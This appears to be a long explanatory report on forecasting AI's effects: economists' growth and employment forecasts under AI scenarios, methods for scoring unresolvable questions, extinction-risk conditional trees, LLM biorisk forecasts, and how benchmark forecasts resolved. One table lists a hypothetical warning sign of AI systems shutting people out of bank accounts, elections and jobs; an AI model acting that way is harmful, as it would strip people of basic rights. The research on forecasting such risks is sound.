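These are the median forecasts of average annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services that the country produces:

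| Group | Period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI specialists | 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Economists | 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI specialists | 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
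| Superforecasters | 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress and still expected growth close to the recent average of 2.4%. These answers are consistent, because weighting their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by their scenario probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. Even their forecast for the rapid scenario is less than one percentage point above the recent average, and that scenario has a weight of only 14%.

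Their 2.5% is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the same period. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%, while the White House budget office forecast 2.8%. Small differences in growth also add up. If growth moved steadily between the forecasts for the two periods, GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast.

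The economists most often explained modest growth by saying that firms take a long time to adopt new technology, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. No group's median came close to the growth of around 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed. Karger and colleagues concede that participants may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

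The timing of the questions also helps to explain the low figures for 2025–2029. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, after that period ends, so even people who expected rapid progress could reasonably think most of the effect would come later. The forecasts for 2045–2049 better show what people think very capable AI would do. For those years, the AI specialists expected 5.3% growth in the rapid scenario, while the economists expected 3.5%.

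For employment, the main measure was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected 58.3% in 2050 overall, 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They attribute "roughly half" of the decline in the rapid scenario to AI, although their calculation gives 60%. They caution that worlds with fast and slow AI progress may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

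In the rapid scenario, the economists expected unemployment to reach only 6% in 2050. The labour force could still be much smaller, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The economists also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of national wealth, up from 71.2% in 2023, while superforecasters expected 75%.

The economists' medians for the rapid scenario don't show how uncertain they were. Their typical 10th–90th percentile range for growth in 2045–2049 was 1% to 7%. Their pooled distribution gave about a 14% chance that labour force participation would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

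Forecasts explained little of what people wanted governments to do. The public and the economists had fairly similar expectations for growth and work, but 57.1% of the public supported a guaranteed federal job for anyone who wanted one, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, with 71.8% in favor.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

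In 2025 an analysis by Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues extended the variance decomposition so that it also separates the scenarios. They had asked for ranges only in the rapid scenario and overall, so they combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. These are the results for economists, as shares of the total variance:

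| Source of variation | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
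| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from individuals' uncertainty about the economy at any given level of AI capability. Disagreement about the economy within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance in near-term growth forecasts, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for only 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

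Combining the slow and moderate scenarios makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. Economists disagreed more about the probability of the slow scenario than about that of the rapid one, and the middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. The decomposition counts any resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy. A rough calculation suggests that this matters little for near-term growth. The 43-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3, and growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so the miscounted disagreement has a variance of about 0.04. This is less than 2% of the total variance of 2.2, far below 16.1%.

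The results for 2050 are harder to defend because the scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 but not in the 20 years after that. Two economists could agree completely about 2030 and about how AI affects growth, but expect very different AI in 2045. The decomposition would again count this as disagreement about the economy. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050, compared with 11.6% for 2030.

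Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants could imagine different versions of the same scenario. In their written explanations, participants who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics, so the organisers think the effect was limited. The organisers also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because the forecasts implied impossible variances. The finding is fairly convincing for growth before 2030, but it doesn't settle Cunningham's question for the longer term.

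LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the responses provide a partial check. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the main study's median of 10%, but expected growth of 3.0% in that scenario for 2025–2029, close to the main study's 3.3%. Both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5%. They had almost the same view of near-term growth despite quite different views of AI progress, which is consistent with beliefs about AI progress having little effect on such forecasts.

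The choice of panel explains the higher probabilities in LEAP at least as well as a change in expectations does. Karger and colleagues see them as early evidence that people now expect faster AI progress, but LEAP's experts had already given a rapid scenario an average chance of 23% in the summer of 2025, before the main study began. They had also expected AI to assist 18% of working hours in 2030, while the economists in the later study expected 10.1%. FRI has not yet published a comparison of the same people's answers about these scenarios over time.

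## How forecasts are scored when no outcome can be seen

Economists' forecasts of American growth for 2045–2049 can't be scored for more than twenty years, and if humanity goes extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to reward the people who predicted it. Some questions never get an observable answer, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Organisers who want to reward careful work on such questions need a substitute for the outcome. FRI and researchers close to it have tried three: the forecasts of another skilled group, the votes of a later panel, and earlier events that should change people's beliefs about the distant outcome.

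### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with good records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person then predicts the median forecast of the other team, and the prize shrinks as the squared error grows:

error = (f − m)²

where f is the person's forecast and m is the other team's median. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and the other team's median is 100 million. Counting in millions, someone who said 120 has an error of 400, and someone who said 200 has an error of 10,000. The organisers can pay out on the day the tournament closes.

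This looks circular because neither team's forecast has to match anything in the world. The usual defence is that strangers can agree most easily on the truth. According to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects everyone else to try to be accurate, they will converge on the most accurate answer.

Karger and colleagues show what this requires with three invented forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer to the pandemic question. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable once all three forecasters have settled on it, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number, then 500 million is the only stable answer. This result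 depends on the belief that careful people will reach the same answer, and that belief is doubtful for AI risk. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, two careful groups remained far apart after months of argument.

A second model in the paper shows how the prize affects people who also care about being right. Let α be the weight a forecaster puts on the truth and π the weight of the prize. Her best report is then a weighted average:

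report = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say) / (α + π)

Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's research is equally likely to err in either direction. A forecaster's own estimate is then also her best guess of what the others will say, so she reports it honestly, and a larger prize makes more research worth her while. But if she thinks the others will be too low by some amount, she should lower her own report by π/(α + π) of that amount, where π is the weight she gives the prize and α the weight she gives the truth. A larger prize therefore increases conformity as well as effort. If the prize weighs three times as much as the truth, she moves three quarters of the way from her own estimate to a forecast she believes is wrong.

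Karger and colleagues answer that nobody has reason to expect bias from a team known to be well calibrated. That is reasonable for questions like the ones on which the team earned its record. But no team has a record on extinction by 2100, and many people who worry about AI do think superforecasters are biased.

Private knowledge creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who finds it won't change the team's median without persuading colleagues. And some knowledge isn't public. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model's test results would earn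 more under reciprocal scoring by forecasting as though those results didn't exist.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment with questions whose answers would be known within the month. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Everyone forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. For each quantity, they gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

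The organisers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win $100 for forecasts close to the real outcomes, and another could win the same prize for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who got the money. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed with each other on accuracy. The errors below are medians on a scale where zero is the control group's mean, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

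| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people paid for matching actual outcomes, and both groups beat the control group. On the five-percentile measure, the first group did slightly worse than the second, a statistically significant difference. That measure is a poor one because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so a person gets the best expected score by entering the same number five times. The first group may have scored worse because it gave wider ranges, not because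 it knew less.

The experiment shows that a prize for matching good forecasters can make ordinary people work as carefully as a prize for matching real outcomes. It doesn't test the circular part of the method, because the superforecasters whom people were trying to match were themselves competing to match real outcomes. Nobody on either team has that incentive on a question about 2100.

The same paper reports a trial closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first under existing policies and then under 13 alternatives, such as a national mask mandate. The prize depended on how close a forecast was to the other team's median. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies by expected lives saved in 2020 in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). They expected a combination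 of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 that year.

Nobody can check that figure, but we can check the forecasts of total deaths under existing policies. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was also near 280,000, a forecaster who had correctly said 379,000 would have lost money for it. The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing a consensus that may be wrong. The teams could still have ranked the policies correctly, since a team can misjudge the size of an epidemic but correctly judge which measures slow it most. But their agreement isn't evidence that the ranking is right if they read the same studies and overlooked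 the same things.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. So most seem not to have misreported their beliefs to score better, at least over two weeks and with teammates watching.

### Who predicted the others best in the XPT

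The XPT applied the idea on a larger scale by giving participants bonuses for predicting each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy. It found that the participants who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk.

This pattern does not necessarily favour the low estimates, even if people who understand other forecasters well also tend to understand the world well. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts and have far more practice at forecasting tournaments, so the pattern may partly be a difference between the two groups. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. If a typical participant puts a risk at 1%, someone who agrees and assumes that everyone else does too will predict the group correctly without any insight. Someone who says 10% and makes the same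 assumption will be far off. The result would then show only which opinion was common in the tournament.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that the work would be worth doing even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead. Over that range, organisers can eventually compare the two kinds of score. If the people who best predicted their peers' forecasts in 2022 turn out to have the best Brier scores on questions that resolve in 2030, that will be some reason to trust reciprocal scores.

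### A later panel as the judge

Intersubjective resolution settles a question by asking people what happened. Unlike in reciprocal scoring, the judges give their verdict after the event, when they can look at the evidence. The XPT named Nick Bostrom as the only judge of its question about artificial general intelligence, while LEAP leaves the verdict on its question to a majority of its panellists.

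Some forecasts can hardly be scored without judges. In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP asked how fast AI would progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, much like the three in the later study of the American economy. No statistical agency will report which scenario came true, so LEAP asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

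FRI's November 2025 report originally presented the first of these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers including Yarrow Bouchard and the blogger titotal objected, and FRI corrected the wording the same month. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference is easy to miss because both quantities are percentages and both rise when people expect faster progress. But three people with very different beliefs could each have answered 23%:

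| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 75% | – | 46% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | 10% | 23% | 0% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Ada's expected share is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 10 = 23%. Ben is sure that progress won't be rapid but thinks about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Cleo thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will be slow to admit it, so her expected share is 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0 = 23%. We therefore can't infer what the panel's members believe about AI from an average of 23%.

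Even Ada's best answer depends on how FRI scores it. FRI uses squared error for this question, so she should give the expected share of 23%. If FRI scored by plain distance, she should give her median, which is 10%, because she thinks a 10% share is four times as likely as a 75% share. Few panellists probably worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster said later that he had thought the question asked for a probability. If others made the same mistake, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions. Correcting the report doesn't fix this, because nobody knows who answered which question.

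The error also affects comparisons over time. In February 2026 the median LEAP economist gave a 20% chance of rapid progress in answer to a question that did ask for probabilities. The 23% from 2025 can't serve as a baseline for this figure, so the similarity between the two isn't evidence that opinion was stable.

Bouchard (2025) also objects, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, that panellists had to choose among three scenarios with no option for "none of these". The slow scenario already has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Someone who considers even this far too optimistic has to count a less advanced future as "slow", and the 28% doesn't distinguish that person from someone who expects the slow scenario to come true as written. Offering only these three scenarios may also make moderate progress seem like the sensible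 middle. Panellists were asked for the "best match", so their answers aren't wrong, but a reader who sees only the label "slow progress" will misunderstand them.

FRI had good reasons for using the panel's vote. The institute can score the answers in 2030, and it can ask a stubborn panellist who would call any future "rapid" to predict his colleagues' votes instead of giving his own opinion. A question about the chance that most panellists will choose "rapid" would keep these advantages and produce a real probability, but of the panel's verdict rather than of rapid progress itself. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 15% of the time if it didn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, which is 1.5 times the chance of rapid progress. LEAP's question on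 artificial general intelligence has the same gap in principle, though a detailed definition should help to keep it small.

The simplest fix is to ask panellists separately what they think will happen, which nobody can score, and what they think the panel will say, which FRI can score. The two answers together would distinguish Ada from Ben and Cleo, but they would not correct for changes in the judges. The 2030 panel will consist of whoever is still taking part, and people who have lived through five years of fast change may call it "moderate". Panellists will also have a stake in the question they vote on, although one vote among several hundred gives them little power to improve their own scores.

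### Finding earlier events that matter

Organisers can avoid judges by scoring forecasts of observable earlier events, like the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. Choosing these events is difficult. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's attempt to do so systematically for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which the paper defines as the population falling below 5,000.

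FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named events that might happen by about 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, imagined that it had happened, and looked for a further event by about 2050, then another by about 2070. The answers form a tree in which each branch is an event that may or may not occur and each tip is a revised probability of extinction. FRI offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

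To rank questions, McCaslin and colleagues compute the value of information, which is the improvement that a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score on extinction if she learns the answer. A person who believes a probability p and reports it has an expected logarithmic score of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is largest at 50%, where she is least sure, and zero at 0% and 100%. If U is extinction and c is the earlier event, then

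value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U if c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U if not c))]

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%. She gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it did. If it doesn't appear, she must lower her estimate to 5%, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one: (10 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8 = 5%.

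| | Chance | Probability of extinction | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she knows | – | 10% | 0.325 |
| The sign appears | 20% | 30% | 0.611 |
| It does not | 80% | 5% | 0.199 |

The average score after she learns the answer is 0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281, so the question is worth 0.325 − 0.281 = 0.044. She could gain at most 0.325, by learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The warning sign therefore removes about 14% of her uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because the raw value is always tiny for people who start out nearly certain.

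A question about a more dramatic event can be less informative. The forecaster might think a disaster has only a 1% chance of happening but would raise her estimate from 10% to 90%. A question about that disaster removes between 5% and 6% of her uncertainty, less than half as much as the question about the milder, likelier warning.

The survey asked people to revise inconsistent answers, such as giving a 10% chance of extinction overall but a 60% chance if a warning sign appeared, when that sign had a 20% chance of appearing.

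### How informative the questions were

Eight sceptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration rated the best of the new questions. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. These are the two most informative of each kind:

| Question | Origin | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
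| AI systems shut many people in a country out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (by mid-2027) | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A machine passes the version of the Turing test on which Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor have a bet (by 2029) | Platforms | 0.27% |

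Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions weren't written to inform anyone about extinction, so this gap is less impressive than it sounds. Both averages were also small, and they came from eight people with similar views. One person's strong opinion raised the average for the question about people being shut out of elections and bank accounts, and at least one rater learned little or nothing from every question on the list.

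The screening was shaky too. FRI couldn't ask busy experts to rate all 75 questions, so it asked colleagues who knew the experts' views to guess which questions the experts would value. The superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. As a check, FRI kept two randomly chosen questions that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. When eleven experts rated the shortlist properly, one of the two came second, so FRI may well have discarded good questions.

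Even the best question leaves nearly 94% of these superforecasters' uncertainty unresolved. Several events together could resolve more of it, so FRI also asked them to estimate the risk under all 16 combinations of four events, which is hard when some combinations are very unlikely.

A tree only partly works as a way of scoring people. In 2030 FRI will be able to check who gave good probabilities for the warning signs, and whether people then change their minds as they said they would. But nobody will learn in 2030 whether 30% was the right probability of extinction given the warning sign. A forecaster could therefore score very well on all the warning signs and still be wrong about how likely extinction is given any of them.

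Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for forecasts of cause and effect. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster who is certain that masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths in worlds with a mask mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. To avoid this problem in their own tournament, they told forecasters to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that nothing else changed. A government deciding what to do about AI needs to know what its policies would cause, but a tree of warning signs can include events that don't cause the outcome, just as smoke is a sign of fire without causing it.

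### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

FRI applied conditional forecasting to a more immediate danger in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how the risk would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached various levels of skill. These are the median expert's answers:

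| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the general forecasters also expected higher risk from more capable models and a large benefit from the safeguards. In the experts' forecasts, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that the influenza capability adds, or about nine tenths. The caution about mask mandates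 applies here too, because a world with such a law may also have a more competent government, and some experts may have credited the safeguards with that government's effect.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the test on o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They found that o3 already performed as well as a top team. FRI thinks models had probably also reached another listed capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

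Taken literally, the answers imply that the experts should now put the annual risk at about 1.5%, five times their original figure. The answers are consistent only if the experts thought early success on the test was unlikely. The survey asked them to imagine models passing in early 2026, and a person who held both median views could give that at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. So o3's result should have been a large surprise, which is the kind of event conditional forecasts are meant to prepare people for.

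There are reasons to hesitate before multiplying by five. An expert who imagined AI matching virologists may have pictured a system more capable overall than o3, one that could also guide a beginner through laboratory work. If so, the 1.5% was a forecast for that situation, and a pass by a weaker model is less informative than the expert assumed it would be. The mistake about timing also doesn't show that the 1.5% was too high or too low. Knowing how fast AI is improving and knowing what a terrorist could do with it are different kinds of expertise, and the biologists in the study were more likely to have the second.

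A follow-up study directly tested whether people would revise their forecasts. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked forecasters to predict the result. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said they would expect the risk to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, which gives FRI a specific prediction of their behaviour to check.

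The range of the participants' forecasts of the risk narrowed notably after the trial. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may be the convergence usual in a Delphi panel.

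## How forecasts made from 2016 to 2022 came out

The oldest forecasts that can now be checked are from the first ESPAI, in 2016. Besides HLMI and FAOL, AI Impacts asked respondents about 32 narrower tasks, from games to housework. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to, whether or not anyone had built one.

### Tasks that AI researchers dated in 2016

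The dates in this selection are the years in which the averaged forecasts reached 50%, rounded to the nearest year.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Closest achievement | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | It played small tables, not a tournament with thousands of entrants |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019 | It read data from the game directly and was not reliably better than the very best |
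| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | None by 2022 | A laboratory might have managed it with a year's effort |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | Its training data contained many such programs |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Grades depend on the teacher, and the essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors |
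| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025, when the best student had 90 | The company reported its own score, on problems already public |

Hardly any of these forecasts can be scored without dispute. StarCraft is the clearest example, because AlphaStar either never met the condition or met it three years early, depending on how strictly the condition is read. But the Putnam date was off by about 25 years on any reasonable reading. The essay date was about three years too late, and the laundry date was too early.

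Counting the early and late errors so far doesn't show that researchers always underestimate AI. A forecast of 2022 can already have proved too early or too late, but a forecast of 2050 can only have proved too late or still be open. The long-range forecasts that have already resolved are therefore bound to make the panel look too cautious. The same researchers put a best-selling novel written by AI at 2049, and nobody can yet say whether that was too early.

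The forecasts in the 2022 ESPAI have had less time to be tested, but the one about writing a sorting program in Python is odd. Respondents gave a date of around 2027, three years later than the 2016 respondents had, although programmers were already using AI to write this kind of code. The wording of the question may explain this. It described a system that is given a definition of a sorted list and some examples of the sorting method at work, and has to write the program from those. Respondents who took this literally could have thought that existing systems were only repeating programs they had seen. Others may not have tried the tools.

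### A contest on test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wanted forecasts that were easier to check. In August 2021 his group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform which pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, with more money for later years.

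Two of the tests became standard measures of language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the system must supply its own answers. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tests measured how well systems recognised actions in short videos and how well they recognised pictures altered to fool them. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results, and the exact MMLU score comes from Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

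| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had expected a score slightly above 50% to take until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that pace surprisingly fast. Someone had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

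The contest asked forecasters for full probability distributions. The MATH and MMLU scores both fell in the far tail of the crowd's distribution, where the forecasters had put very little probability. The two vision results were also towards the edges, but the forecasters had given those regions a reasonable amount of probability.

The MATH result involved some bad luck. Google announced its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If the announcement had come a day later, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, the result of a contest that uses the score on a single date can depend on such accidents of timing. But this doesn't excuse the forecasters, since a distribution for a quantity that jumps should be wide.

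### Whether the forecasters were to blame

The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and published his predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result without the cap. His MATH forecast had not reached the cap. He thought the MATH result of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with better software, and he called his prediction "quite poor".

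Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the 2026 MATH score. They used different software, with no cap. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given AI only about a 25% chance of beating it even four years later. Low pay, weak software and ignorance of AI therefore can't fully explain the miss.

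One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters could have done better without knowing about Minerva. Few systems had attempted MATH in 2021, and scores on a new test often rise sharply once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who collected such cases would still have expected a score well below 50% but would have given high scores more than a negligible chance. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, though the cases were already available in 2021.

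Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd, because he had been less optimistic than the crowd and considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. But nobody had recorded those colleagues' forecasts, and a year later he had reason to change his mind about experts.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with those of Hypermind and Metaculus. The best MATH score by the deadline was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both are close to the middle, where results should often fall if a forecast is good. The Metaculus crowd had expected slightly faster progress than he had on both tests, and he judged its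 forecasts slightly better overall.

Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. In July their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods of two existing systems should give 74.2%, so the crowd was predicting that a year of research would achieve less than this combination. His warning was public for weeks before forecasts closed in mid-August, and the result was again far outside the crowd's range. One participant suspected that Hypermind's display of the current score had drawn poorly informed people towards low numbers.

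This participant did not forecast on the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. Another reader thought he should have used that knowledge, since a prediction market is meant to gather information. Others replied that this would have broken an obligation to OpenAI. Without him, the crowd lacked one of its best-informed members, as sometimes happens in LEAP. By mid-2022 or soon after, some people could have looked up the answer that the crowd was trying to predict.

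The rules also had a large effect on the MATH result. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. A method for picking the best of the model's attempted solutions raised its score by about ten points, but OpenAI had trained that method on data that the rules excluded. In August, after the deadline, another group reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code. That result would not have counted even before the deadline, because the question assumed that the system had no calculator.

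Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his numbers, which few forecasters do. He had correctly expected larger models to account for most of the gain on MMLU, but had overlooked that they would also learn from more data. On MATH, he had expected researchers to train models on more mathematical text than Minerva had seen, but OpenAI used far less. These errors partly cancelled out, so his forecast was somewhat more accurate than the reasoning behind it. He also cautions that two good results aren't much of a track record.

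By the end of 2024, the best score on the MATH dataset was 94.8%, leaving little room for improvement, according to the Metaculus question *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025* (Barnett, 2021). The final community forecast was 95%, but this accuracy is unimpressive because people could read the results by the closing date.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

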